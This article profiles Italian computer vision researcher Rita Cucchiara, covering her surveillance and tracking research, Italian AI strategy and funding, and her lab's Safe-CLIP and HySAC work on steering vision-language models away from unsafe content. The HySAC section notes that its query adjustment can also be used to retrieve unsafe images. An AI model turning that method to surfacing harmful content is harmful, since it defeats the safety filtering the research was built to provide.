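# Rita Cucchiara on AI research, risk and regulation in Italy

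## Her career and her research on people in images, from 1989 to 2021

Rita Cucchiara (born in Modena in 1965) is an Italian computer engineer who works on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. She earned a degree in electronic engineering at the University of Bologna in 1989 and a doctorate there in 1993, with a period of study at University College London. After five years as a researcher at the University of Ferrara, she returned to Modena in 1998 as associate professor at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (UNIMORE), a public university in northern Italy. She became full professor of computer engineering in 2005. These dates follow her March 2025 CV on UNIMORE's website. An October 2023 CV from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, *Rita Cucchiara Curriculum Vitae*, dates the doctorate to 1992 and lists her post at Ferrara as associate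 professor.

At UNIMORE she founded AImageLab, a computer vision and AI laboratory that she headed from 2000. By 2025 it had more than 60 researchers, teachers and students. Much of its earlier work concerned people on video, and her CV lists biometrics and video surveillance among her fields. She coordinated two projects in that area, a NATO-funded project with Israel (BESAFE, 2007–09) and a European project (THIS, 2009–11). In 2018 the International Association for Pattern Recognition gave her its Maria Petrou Prize for work on pattern recognition and video surveillance. She has also held several national posts in AI policy, and has been UNIMORE's rector since 1 November 2025.

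### Finding a moving person with a fixed camera

When a fixed camera films a courtyard, most of the picture hardly changes, so a computer can find people by keeping an image of the empty courtyard and looking for pixels that differ from it. Engineers call this background subtraction. Keeping that image accurate is hard because the light shifts, cars park and leave, and people cast shadows. Cucchiara, Grana and colleagues described a system for this, which they named Sakbot, in *Detecting moving objects, ghosts, and shadows in video streams* (2003).

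Sakbot keeps a few past frames, typically one in every ten, along with the previous background. For each pixel, it picks the median colour, which is the stored colour with the smallest total distance to the others. The distance between two colours is their largest difference in red, green or blue.

This example uses invented numbers for one pixel of grey paving and leaves out the previous background to keep the sums short. Four samples show paving: (120, 118, 110), (122, 119, 111), (121, 120, 112) and (119, 118, 109). A fifth, (40, 45, 90), shows a passing blue coat. The first sample's distances from the others are 2, 2, 1 and 80, a total of 85. The totals for the other paving samples are 88, 87 and 86, and the coat's is 322. The first sample has the lowest total, so the background value is (120, 118, 110). A plain average would have been about (104, 104, 106), because the coat pulls it down.

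Next comes the subtraction. The program measures the same largest-channel gap between the new frame and the background, and any pixel above a low threshold becomes a candidate. A shadow on the paving passes this test just as a person does, so a second test has to separate them. It uses hue, saturation and value (brightness) instead of red, green and blue. A shadow darkens a surface within limits but leaves its colour roughly alone. A pixel therefore counts as shadow if all three of these conditions hold:

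- the ratio of new brightness to background brightness lies between a lower bound α and an upper bound β;
- the saturation has changed by no more than a set amount;
- the hue has changed by no more than a set angle.

With a subtraction threshold of 20, α = 0.4, β = 0.9, a saturation limit of 0.1 and a hue limit of 30° (all invented too), four new values at our pixel come out like this:

| What is there | New value | Largest gap | Brightness ratio | Saturation change | Hue change | Result |
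|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paving | (123, 119, 112) | 3 | not needed | not needed | not needed | background |
| Paving in shadow | (72, 71, 66) | 48 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 2° | shadow |
| Red jacket | (72, 30, 28) | 88 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 45° | object |
| Grey coat | (72, 70, 66) | 48 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 8° | shadow (wrong) |

The last row describes a weakness. In Cucchiara and her colleagues' own tests, most of the pixels Sakbot missed were parts of a car window that it had misclassified as shadow.

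The program then joins neighbouring candidate pixels into blobs and discards blobs that are too small or contain no pixel with a large difference. Some of the remaining blobs may be "ghosts", which mark places where there is no object. For example, if a parked car has become part of the background and then drives off, the bare tarmac differs from the stored image and subtraction produces a ghost. Sakbot identifies ghosts by estimating optical flow, the apparent motion of the pixels, inside each blob. The average flow is close to zero for a ghost but higher for a moving object.

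The label determines how the background is updated. Pixels under a moving object and its shadow keep their old background value, while pixels under a ghost take the new median, as do all other pixels. Many earlier systems made this choice pixel by pixel and never updated a pixel that looked like foreground, so ghosts remained permanently because only an update could remove them.

The test case was a car reversing out of a parking space, starting at frame 65. By about frame 103, when the car had cleared the space, Sakbot left almost no ghost pixels. A version that used only the median took about forty frames to recover and still made sizeable errors, and the pixel-by-pixel version never removed the ghost. Sakbot ran at about 10 frames a second on an ordinary PC of the time, with small frames of 320 by 240 pixels. One car is weak evidence for a numerical comparison, though the team also ran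 the system in homes, in an "intelligent room", on US highways and in outdoor surveillance.

### Hiding faces, and keeping them

Three years later Sakbot became the first stage of a privacy tool, which Cucchiara, Prati and Vezzani (2006) described in *A system for automatic face obscuration for privacy purposes*. They wrote that demand for security was rising, but called the protection of privacy one of citizens' fundamental rights. They saw a need for automatic tools to protect people's identity, "especially in public video surveillance".

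Their system follows each person across several overlapping cameras. During set-up, one person walks through the scene alone so the program can learn how points on the ground in one view map to points in the next. When someone enters the area where two views overlap, the program projects the position of their feet into the other view and gives the nearest person there the same label. To find the head, it combines two maps. One scores how well edges fit a head-sized ellipse, and the other scores how well colours match a model of skin and hair built from about 400 sample heads. The program takes the best-scoring point as the centre of the head and covers the head.

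In tests on four campus cameras, the system kept the right label in 65 of 69 handovers across five videos. Tracking a head through the video also helped with small faces. A standard detector working frame by frame found nothing smaller than 40 by 40 pixels. The tracking version found the head in 99 to 100% of frames in two short clips where faces averaged 31 by 39 and 25 by 31 pixels.

The design hides faces from whoever watches the screen, but it is meant to save the face images for later, authorised access "for security purposes". To blur a passer-by, the system must first detect that person and follow them from camera to camera, which is most of what a surveillance system does. How much privacy it gives therefore depends on who holds the authorisation, which the paper leaves open. The opening of this technical paper is the closest thing here to a stated view of Cucchiara's on surveillance,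 but she wrote it with two other people. It supports the claim that she has worked on protecting identity in public video, but shows little about what limits she would set on cameras or face recognition.

### The Duke recordings

A later dataset raised the same issue far more sharply. In *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking*, Ristani, Solera and colleagues (2016) released 85 minutes of video from each of eight cameras on Duke University's campus in North Carolina, showing more than 2,700 people. Cucchiara was one of the five authors and one of two from Modena. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

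The paper also offered a new way to score trackers. In its main example, airport security is following a suspect. One tracker loses him at the checkpoint and then assigns him a new identity, so it identifies him correctly for only 67% of his path. Another switches between two identities seven times but identifies him correctly for 83% of his path, which leads to an arrest at the gate. Older measures ranked the first tracker higher because they counted identity switches. The new measures rank the second higher because they count the frames in which each person is correctly identified. The paper listed sports, security and surveillance as applications where knowing who is where matters.

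In April 2019 Duke took the data offline. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), the university's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space, with the data available on request, but the researchers had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Ergys Ristani, then at Duke, said that posters had warned passers-by and that nobody had asked to be left out. Carlo Tomasi, the Duke professor who supervised Ristani, took full responsibility and apologised. He said he had never worked on facial recognition and had recorded the video to study the motion of objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". The article has no comment from Cucchiara.

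By then, others had used the data. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, traced it to papers from four Chinese companies that sell surveillance technology (SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk), to papers from two Chinese military institutions, and to work backed by the US Department of Homeland Security. Harvey's argument doesn't depend on bad faith by anyone at Duke or Modena. The stated aim was to speed up multi-camera tracking, and all of these users did that. Tomasi is right that the mathematics would also track fish, but his reply is less convincing for a paper whose running example is a suspect in an airport.

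### Training on people who do not exist

In Sakbot, engineers chose each rule and threshold by hand. With deep learning, a neural network instead learns to recognise a pedestrian from a great many labelled examples, and does not need a model of the empty scene. But people have to film and label those examples. For the Duke data, five people spent a year marking paths.

In 2021, Cucchiara and her co-authors published *MOTSynth* at the computer vision conference ICCV, in which they tried to replace the filming altogether. They gave privacy as a motive, noting that European data protection law restricts recording people without authorisation, and cited the withdrawal of the Duke data as an example of the problem.

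They built their dataset inside the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They placed cameras and planned crowd movements in 256 scenes, added 128 scenes from JTA, an earlier dataset by the Modena group, and recorded each scene once by day and once by night. This produced 768 clips, with about 1.38 million frames and 40.8 million boxes drawn around pedestrians. Varying the clothes, hair and bags of 579 game characters gave 9,519 distinct identities. The manual work took 16 hours, because the game engine tracks each character's position and generates the labels automatically.

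To test it, the team trained four detectors on MOTSynth and, separately, on COCO, a large collection of real photographs. They then tried both versions of each detector on real street video from MOT17, which has crowded scenes, and MOT20, which has extremely dense ones. The scores are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms, up to a perfect 100.

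| Detector | MOT17, trained on COCO | MOT17, trained on MOTSynth | MOT20, trained on COCO | MOT20, trained on MOTSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 69.8 | 71.9 | 42.4 | 53.7 |
| CenterNet | 67.0 | 70.7 | 39.4 | 51.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 76.7 | 79.0 | 43.7 | 53.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 77.0 | 78.8 | 43.7 | 54.0 |

Training on the game footage gave better results every time. The variety of people seems to have mattered more than the amount of footage. Faster R-CNN's score on MOT17 rose from 69.7 to 78.6 when it was trained on the same scenes as JTA but with more varied-looking people, and adding all the remaining training clips raised it by only another 0.4. For re-identification, the task of matching the same person across different views, a model trained on MOTSynth scored 75.2 on MOT17, compared with 69.1 for one trained on two real datasets.

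The tracking results were more mixed. The usual tracking score, MOTA, starts at 100 and subtracts missed people, false alarms and identity switches as a share of all true detections. On MOT17, a tracker called Tracktor scored 56.9 with synthetic training alone, against 53.5 for the original version, which had also trained on real MOT17 video. On MOT20, synthetic training alone gave 43.7, against 52.6 for an improved Tracktor, and further training on real MOT20 footage raised the score to 56.5. The authors attributed the shortfall from synthetic training to the game scenes being less crowded. Even the "solely synthetic" training relied indirectly on real images, because all the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a collection of real photographs.

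For ordinary street scenes, *MOTSynth* makes a good case that nobody needs to film thousands of students again. This protects the people who would have appeared in the training data, but not those whom a finished tracker will follow. According to the paper's supplement, the dataset was designed specifically for surveillance applications.

A broader objection to this research is that its methods are useful to people who watch others. Kalluri and Agnew (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, examined more than 40,000 computer vision papers and patents and found that surveillance patents had drawn on the field's research more than 11,000 times. They blamed a norm across the field rather than a few bad actors. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2025, and Nature Asia reported that 90% of a random sample of papers extracted data about humans, often while calling them "objects".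 The Sakbot paper similarly calls a walking person a "moving visual object", but it is open about the application and puts video surveillance first in its opening list of uses. A patent doesn't prove that a system was deployed, and figures for a whole field can't show how any one laboratory's work was used. Still, the objection requires only that the methods be useful for surveillance, and the Modena papers present them as such.

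AImageLab has recently worked mainly on multimodal generative AI, which links images and text, and on making such systems trustworthy. But Cucchiara's 2025 CV still lists infrastructure security projects under video surveillance.

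## National laboratories and Italy's AI strategies, 2018 to 2026

From 2018 Cucchiara also worked on how Italy should organise and fund AI research, first as director of a national laboratory and then as a co-author of two government strategies.

### A laboratory spread over the country

CINI is a consortium of Italian public universities for computing research. In June 2018 it set up a national AI laboratory, CINI AIIS (Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems), which Cucchiara directed until 2021. The laboratory is a network whose members stay in their own universities and institutes, where they form local groups called nodes. The government department that coordinates Italy's intelligence services backed the laboratory, partly so that it would help protect Italian AI as a matter of national security.

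The national AI laboratory began with more than 600 researchers from 40 universities and several research centres, according to FBK Magazine's *600 ricercatori insieme per il nuovo Laboratorio Nazionale di Intelligenza Artificiale* (2018). Cucchiara said then that intelligent machines were a product of human intelligence, and added, "We want it to be Italian too." Two years later, in *AI for Future Italy*, Cucchiara, Giannotti and colleagues counted 55 nodes in 47 universities and research institutions, with more than 1,090 researchers and professors. Her UNIMORE CV gives 55 universities, but that looks like a count of nodes, since the whole consortium had only 52 universities in 2024 (CINI, 2024). CINI named Carlo Sansone of Naples as the laboratory's director for 2024–27.

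*AI for Future Italy* was the laboratory's main publication under Cucchiara, who edited it with three colleagues. They made six recommendations:

- a coordination centre in the prime minister's office, with one board of ministries and another of scientists and companies;
- a national research project lasting about ten years, covering both basic research and applications;
- AI teaching from school through to retraining at work;
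- permanent posts for young researchers, with higher pay or, failing that, doctoral students and equipment to go with the job;
- support for putting research to use, including a shared platform for data and software and possible tax relief for companies that hire people with doctorates;
- a National Institute of AI.

The editors modelled the institute on INFN, the nuclear physics institute that four universities started in 1951 and that now has sites all over Italy. Up to twenty existing laboratories would become "national labs", smaller groups would join as sections, and one or a few centres would house shared equipment. The editors thought Italy had plenty of good researchers, but that they were scattered across groups that were too small. They also insisted on stable funding. They cited France's plan to spend €1.5 billion in four years and Germany's to spend €3 billion in six, but gave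 no figure for their own.

They justified the spending largely by arguing that, without competitive AI of its own, Italy could become a hostage of countries able to cut off its systems, tamper with them or expose their data.

The editors also named face recognition and the analysis of human behaviour, Cucchiara's field, among technologies that could affect society considerably. They wanted the institutions responsible for privacy, defence and cybersecurity to be involved in these technologies, but they also wanted a "right to research" on critical data, including personal health records and defence and security data. They didn't say who would grant access or on what terms, so it's hard to judge how compatible the two aims are.

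### Two government strategies

From 2018 to 2020, Cucchiara sat on the economic development ministry's expert panel on AI. Its thirty members delivered 82 proposals in July 2020, according to Clifford Chance's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). She then coordinated the AI panel for the 2021–27 national research programme.

In November 2021 three ministries issued a new strategy, the Governo Italiano's *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021). They credited the drafting to a nine-person working group that included Cucchiara, so her CV correctly lists her as a co-author. The text doesn't show which parts she wrote.

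The group's diagnosis, close to that of *AI for Future Italy*, was that Italy had good research but small laboratories and little money. It estimated the private AI market in Italy at €300 million in 2020, about 3% of the European market, although Italy accounts for about 12% of European GDP. It proposed 24 measures: five on talent, eight on research and eleven on the use of AI by companies and public offices. These are some of the larger research and talent measures, with the funding the drafters suggested.

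| Measure | What the drafters proposed | Possible source of money |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Doctorates | More doctoral places, with a fair share for AI | €430 million and €600 million in grants for doctorates |
| A.2 Young researchers | Grants to attract them and keep them in Italy | €600 million for young researchers in any field, plus two smaller funds |
| B.1 Research network | A central hub linked to specialised groups | €1.61 billion for at least ten partnerships |
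| B.2 Shared platform | Open data and software for AI research | €1.58 billion for research infrastructure |
| B.5 Competitions | Teams compete on set problems with measurable results | €1.6 billion for five national centres |
| B.6 Joint projects | Public laboratories work with companies | €1.3 billion for up to twelve regional "ecosystems" |

For companies and public offices, the drafters proposed tax credits or vouchers for hiring people with scientific and technical training, help with certifying high-risk AI products, and a free collection of Italian text for training AI systems.

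The sums in the last column come mostly from Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan, and most were open to other subjects as well as AI. Some funds also appear under several measures. The €600 million for young researchers, for example, is a possible source for three of them. Adding up the column would therefore not give an AI budget, because it would count some money several times and include research on other subjects.

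Italy had already launched a national AI doctorate in 2021, with 200 grants and €16 million, and Cucchiara coordinates the part based in Modena. The research network later became FAIR (Future AI Research). The eight research measures do not include the National Institute of AI that Cucchiara's laboratory had asked for.

In 2023 and 2024 she served on the coordination committee for the next strategy, for 2024–26, and her 2025 CV calls her a co-author of that one too. The government published it in July 2024, with measures for research, public administration, companies and education. The clearest funding figure came in Law 132 of September 2025, which allowed the state to invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications. That money buys stakes in companies, so a university laboratory can't rely on it for funding.

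### FAIR and the end of the recovery money

FAIR brings together universities, research bodies and companies. A foundation acts as the hub, and the research takes place in "spokes", groups around the country, each with its own specialism. The recovery plan set aside €1.61 billion for fifteen planned partnerships, one of them reserved for AI. An equal split would have given each about €107 million, which indicates the scale but is not FAIR's actual budget.

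Cucchiara sat on the foundation's board from 2022 to 2025. According to her 2023 CV from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, she also coordinated a FAIR project on models that combine images and language, and did research for FAIR at the National Research Council in Pisa. Her views on research funding in Italy are therefore well informed but hardly neutral, since she helped write the programme that pointed to this funding, helped govern the foundation that received it and led some of the work.

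FAIR brings existing groups together in one organisation, roughly as she and her colleagues wanted in 2020, but it lacks the permanent income they thought essential. EU rules require countries to meet their recovery-plan targets by 31 August 2026 and set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for final payments. After that, Italy will need other money to keep the researchers and doctoral students the plan paid for. INFN's sites face no such deadline.

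Two other posts gave her a wider view of research funding. She was on the board of the Italian Institute of Technology, a large public research foundation, from 2017 to 2025. In 2020 she joined the board of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning centres, and became head of its Modena unit.

### What she means by sovereignty

Cucchiara has also argued for AI sovereignty in her own name. When her laboratory presented *AI for Future Italy* in July 2020, she said in CINI's *Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia Futura* (2020) that Italy had a duty to assert its scientific autonomy together with Europe. She wanted to base this autonomy on personal rights, privacy, ownership of data and democracy. She called for "technological sovereignty" and independence to benefit society, the environment and the economy, and to revive Italian companies.

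She was more specific about the means in an interview with the newspaper *La Repubblica* in April 2026. Her laboratory, AImageLab, summarised it, much of it in paraphrase, in *Rita Cucchiara’s Interview on La Repubblica* (2026). "We do not compete with OpenAI or large language models," she said. UNIMORE instead adapts open models, which anyone can download and change, to particular problems in manufacturing or finance. For computing power, the summary cites an AI centre in Modena, set up with the American chipmaker NVIDIA, where researchers and companies share processors. She also wanted Europe to invest in infrastructure, research and talent to avoid depending on imported know-how.

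Cucchiara has mentioned links with companies in nearly everything she has said on the subject. As director of CINI AIIS, she told Blitz quotidiano that she wanted a lasting connection between research, industry and institutions. As rector, she told Reggionline at the opening of the UNIMORE AI Center that it would house 60 researchers and doctoral students and work with local companies. The university signed agreements that day with the packaging company Tetra Pak and the American chipmaker AMD. In the 2026 interview, she said that companies come to UNIMORE "for know-how, not for low-cost labor".

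This was also the theme of her panel at Forum PA, a conference on public administration, on 10 June 2026. The university ministry's programme, MUR (2026), lists her as moderator of "Ponti Digitali" ("Digital Bridges"), an hour-long session on universities and companies in the age of AI, with her UNIMORE colleague Lorenzo Baraldi as speaker. A working group of the Italian rectors' conference promoted the session, according to Sassuolo 2000's *La Rettrice Unimore porta l’intelligenza artificiale dentro l’alleanza tra università, imprese* (2026). Moderating the panel shows that the subject matters to her, but it isn't evidence of a new position.

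Funding limits these efforts. Leonardo, the supercomputer that Cucchiara and colleagues described in 2020 as a key enabler for Italian AI, had funding of €240 million, half from the EU and half from Italian institutions. The region contributed €2 million to the UNIMORE AI Center. By comparison, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. That is roughly $250 million a day, about as much as Leonardo's entire funding.

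These figures seem to rule out a plan for Italy to match the largest American models on its own. Cucchiara doesn't propose that for her university, and adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. Her laboratory shares the cost of its work on large models. Her CV lists ELLIOT, a European project on multimodal language models that runs from 2025 to 2028, and IT4LIA, one of the EU's "AI factories", which the computing centre CINECA coordinates.

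Open models also remove part of the danger that she and her colleagues described in 2020. A university that has its own copy of a model can keep using it if the supplier closes its account. But if the company that trains the models stops releasing new ones, Modena is left with an ageing copy. Hardware is a harder problem, because NVIDIA and AMD are both American. Sharing their processors makes better use of scarce equipment but gives Italy and Europe no control over the supply. This approach can give UNIMORE the ability to understand and change the systems it uses, which is valuable but well short of the independence she called for in 2020.

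Her argument about talent holds up better against the spending gap. "It is not a problem of vocation, but of salaries," she said of people who take their doctorates abroad. The 2021 programme that she helped write put yearly doctoral pay at €15,343 in Italy and €48,027 in Germany, so Italian researchers could find better pay without leaving Europe. Raising 200 doctoral grants to the German level would have cost about €6.5 million a year, far less than the price of a supercomputer. Keeping people after their doctorates would cost more, and money alone might not be enough. The Italian government also noted that public research bodies have to follow the same pay rules as the rest of the civil service.

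## Generative AI and the AI Act, 2022 to 2025

Cucchiara was already explaining AI to general readers when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Her book *L'intelligenza non è artificiale* ("Intelligence Is Not Artificial") came out in 2021. According to the blurb in Bazzacco's bookshop listing, AI is neither good nor bad in itself but can become dangerous if people design or use it badly, so it needs international rules.

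The title sums up a view she set out again in *Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro nel tempo della AI-based Economy* (2024), a memo to the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies. Engineers and subject experts choose a system's architecture, the goal it optimises and the data it learns from, so in her view the system's intelligence comes from them. She complained that public debate often treats an "intelligent" machine as if it were a new biological species. Her view doesn't imply that the people who build a system understand it, and in the same memo she accepted that humans often can't readily interpret what these systems learn.

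She was more tentative in a seminar at the University of Macerata in the 2022–23 academic year. In her abstract, *Macchine che riconoscono?* ("Machines that recognise?"), she asked whether there is one intelligence or many, whether a single kind of model could account for all of it, and whether computer vision was now solving the problem of recognition. She suggested that all these questions were perhaps still open. Her more modest examples were AI that monitors people's physical safety and AI that reads manuscripts.

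### ChatGPT, jobs and control

In the abstract Cucchiara called ChatGPT the current "prima donna" of foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. She probably wrote this in spring 2023, since she cited a paper from that April. Italy's privacy authority had blocked ChatGPT on 31 March, according to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023). The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for using so much of it to train its models. In April the authority offered to lift the block if OpenAI made the required changes by the 30th, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*. The service returned at the end of the month.

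Cucchiara seems to have made no published comment on the block. In her abstract, she mentions privacy and the right to be forgotten as topical questions, along with a duty not to demonise technology in advance. That fits the dispute, but she didn't name it, and reading the remark as a verdict on the authority would be a stretch.

Her fullest statement on generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other data) is the memo to the Chamber. It is dated 15 November 2023, though a footnote mentions the upheaval on OpenAI's board, which began two days later.

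Cucchiara thought there was a real risk of job losses, especially in mid-level positions, and that only quick action could contain it. She wanted retraining, tax relief and investment in Italian systems, not just subsidies for workers without the new skills. She expected AI to change work without replacing it, as earlier industrial revolutions had done, and cited OECD research from 2023 in which workers were generally satisfied with AI. But the satisfaction of people who use AI at work is weak evidence about what happens to those who lose their jobs. She also acknowledged that Italy didn't have enough teachers to carry out her plan.

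She wrote that the fear of AI outgrowing human control had led to prejudice, and sometimes to people refusing useful tools. However, she didn't think such fears were entirely unfounded. She considered manipulation, hidden uses and excessive control over information to be real dangers without rules, and she worried that a few companies held a powerful technology that many people use. The memo is mainly about who controls AI and contains little about AI acting against its operators.

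Slides that Cucchiara prepared for companies in about spring 2024 list "excessive power and autonomy" among the potential risks, without elaborating. They end with what she called the greatest risk, failing to understand, use and produce AI. She had already told the Chamber much the same, saying that Italian companies were realising that their main risk was failing to adopt AI, and that failing to produce it was also a risk.

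She was more specific about false information. Systems like ChatGPT, used on their own, can't by their nature guarantee reliability, such as respect for sources, but she thought purpose-built interfaces around them could help. One example in her slides is a UNIMORE prototype that retrieves material before it generates an answer. She listed deepfakes under public information and prevention, and gave the example of a faked video of President Zelensky ordering Ukrainians to surrender. Her laboratory also works on detecting AI-generated images.

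### Redirecting unsafe requests

AImageLab has also tried to change what the models produce. Much of this work concerns CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings, so a search tool can use CLIP to find pictures that match a text. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses the part of CLIP that processes text to interpret prompts. But OpenAI trained CLIP on material collected from the web, so a violent or sexual request gets an embedding similar to those of violent or sexual pictures.

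In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP to place such a request near a harmless version of the same scene. Cucchiara was one of the six authors, and FAIR paid for part of the work. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024.

To show the model what to avoid, the team first needed a safe and an unsafe version of each scene. They started with photographs and captions from COCO. A language model retrained for the purpose rewrote the captions to include something from one of twenty categories, such as violence, nudity, hate or drug use, and an image generator made pictures from the new captions. This produced 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption and image and an unsafe caption and image. Twenty people checked 1,000 of the sets and agreed that 89.6% of the "unsafe" captions and 73.2% of the "unsafe" images were unsafe.

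During training, the program keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP as a reference and adjusts a second copy. In the table below, t and v are a safe caption and image, and t\* and v\* are their unsafe counterparts. T and V are the text and image encoders being trained, and T₀ and V₀ are the frozen ones. Training tries to minimize a weighted sum of four quantities, called losses.

| Loss | Embeddings it brings together | Intended effect |
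|---|---|---|
| Redirection, text to image and back | T(t\*) with V₀(v); V(v\*) with T₀(t) | An unsafe caption finds the safe image, and an unsafe image the safe caption |
| Redirection, same medium | T(t\*) with T₀(t); V(v\*) with V₀(v) | Unsafe items move to where their safe counterparts were |
| Preservation, same medium | T(t) with T₀(t); V(v) with V₀(v) | Safe items stay where they were |
| Preservation, text to image and back | T(t) with V₀(v); V(v) with T₀(t) | Safe captions still match safe images |

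The same-medium losses reward high cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. The other two losses are contrastive, so the right match must also score higher than the other candidates in the same batch. The program divides each candidate's similarity by a small number τ and takes the exponential. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right match's share of the total of these exponentials.

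Suppose, using invented numbers, that τ is 0.1 and the batch has two images. Before training, an unsafe caption has a similarity of 0.5 with its own safe image and 0.6 with the other. The right match's share is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁶), or about 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.5, the share rises to e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁵), or about 0.98, and the loss falls to 0.02.

The preservation losses keep the embeddings of safe captions roughly unchanged, so that a user can put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion without retraining the generator.

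Safe-CLIP's results depended heavily on the prompts. With unsafe prompts from the team's own dataset, it cut the share of Stable Diffusion's images that automatic classifiers flagged as unsafe from 26.2% to 3.6%. With I2P, a collection of real users' prompts, the share fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that steers the generator itself, cut the I2P share to 13.5% at its strong setting, and adding Safe-CLIP lowered it only slightly further, to 13.0%.

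The team also ran searches with real unsafe pictures. When they mixed pictures from a nudity collection with 10,000 harmless ones, unsafe text brought up an unsafe picture first 57.1% of the time with CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. Results were weaker for SMID, a collection of pictures about harm, discrimination and similar subjects. When these pictures were the queries, unsafe text came first 41.4% of the time with CLIP and 34.5% with Safe-CLIP. The paper's text gives a drop of more than 30 points for picture queries in all three collections, but its figures for SMID show a drop of about 7.

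Redirection can also damage the model's existing abilities. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) attributed this to methods that push each unsafe concept towards a single fixed target, as Safe-CLIP does with its pairs. It redirected each concept to the closest safe alternative instead, and recovered up to 8.0% in accuracy over earlier methods on tasks the model was not specifically trained for.

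### Separating unsafe content instead of erasing it

Cucchiara's own group also changed course. In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) argued that erasing unsafe concepts leaves a model less able to tell safe content from unsafe, a distinction content moderators need it to make. Their model, HySAC, keeps both kinds of content but puts them in different places.

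It uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the amount of room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, because a few general items can sit near the centre and many specific ones further out. The team treated an unsafe scene as a special case of a safe one, and a picture as a special case of its caption. They therefore trained the model to place safe captions nearest the centre, followed by safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images.

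To enforce the order, each of the first three items is given a cone that opens away from the centre, and the next item in the same set should lie inside it. The cone's half-angle is ω = arcsin(0.2/(√κ · r)), where κ is the strength of the curvature and r is the length of the embedding. The loss is max(0, φ − ηω), where φ is the next item's angle from the cone's axis and η adjusts the tolerance.

For example, if κ and η are both 1, a safe image with r = 0.4 has a half-angle of 30°, so an unsafe caption 20° off the axis gets no penalty. At r = 0.8 the half-angle is only about 14.5°, and the penalty for the same caption is 5.5°.

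After training, distance from the centre indicates how safe an item is. To answer an unsafe query safely, the program moves the query's embedding towards the centre until it reaches the boundary for safe content, and searches from there. It can also adjust the query to find unsafe content.

The next table gives the percentage of searches in which the target came first. "Mixed" means the collection held both safe and unsafe items.

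| Query | Target | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | Its safe image, safe items only | 36.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 |
| Safe image | Its safe caption, safe items only | 39.8 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| Unsafe caption | The matching safe image, mixed | 2.0 | 8.0 | 30.5 |
| Unsafe image | The matching safe caption, mixed | 4.6 | 19.1 | 42.1 |
| Unsafe caption | Its unsafe image, mixed | 68.4 | 47.7 | 81.1 |
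| Unsafe image | Its unsafe caption, mixed | 67.1 | 32.1 | 80.5 |

The fifth row fits poorly with Safe-CLIP's stated aim of removing unsafe concepts. Given an unsafe caption and a mixed collection, Safe-CLIP returned the matching unsafe image first almost half the time, and the safe one in only 8% of cases. HySAC did much better at both tasks, although the program adjusted its queries to suit the kind of content each test required. The gains in the first two rows come partly from extra training on this kind of data. In the Safe-CLIP paper, a version trained only on the safe pairs scored 48.1 on the second row's test, higher than Safe-CLIP.

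HySAC also returned more safe results than Safe-CLIP in five of six tests with real unsafe pictures. The team couldn't check whether those results were relevant to the query, because no dataset pairs real unsafe pictures with safe alternatives.

HySAC looks better at detecting unsafe images in the main results than it would in use, because those results use a different distance threshold for each of two image collections. A real service would have to choose one threshold without knowing which images it would receive. At 0.52, HySAC caught 99.5% of a nudity collection. At 0.53, it had a false alarm rate of 16.5% and a miss rate of 6.8% on a mixed collection. Using 0.52 for both would raise the false alarm rate on the mixed collection to 43.7%, while using 0.53 for both would miss 10.8% of the nudity collection.

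A model that separates out unsafe content also makes it easier to find, as the last two rows of the table show. Poppi and colleagues acknowledged this and said that the released version would not support searches aimed at unsafe content. That is a weak safeguard, because the paper explains how to run such searches. They argued more convincingly that people can misuse any model of this kind, including the original CLIP, whereas HySAC lets an operator see and block what it classes as unsafe. They also warned against cultural or ideological bias in deciding what counts as safe. This problem would soon arise in a newspaper's picture archive, because the training categories include "suffering", "blood" and "weapons".

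### Rules for the companies that make the models

Safer versions of CLIP help only if someone chooses to install them. In 2023 Cucchiara publicly supported legal duties for companies that make such models.

In November 2023, negotiations were in their final stage on the AI Act, the EU regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. This prompted a group of scientists to address the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* to the Italian government on 26 November. Cucchiara signed as an individual, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. CINI AIIS, which she no longer directed, and the FAIR foundation, on whose board she sat, signed as organisations.

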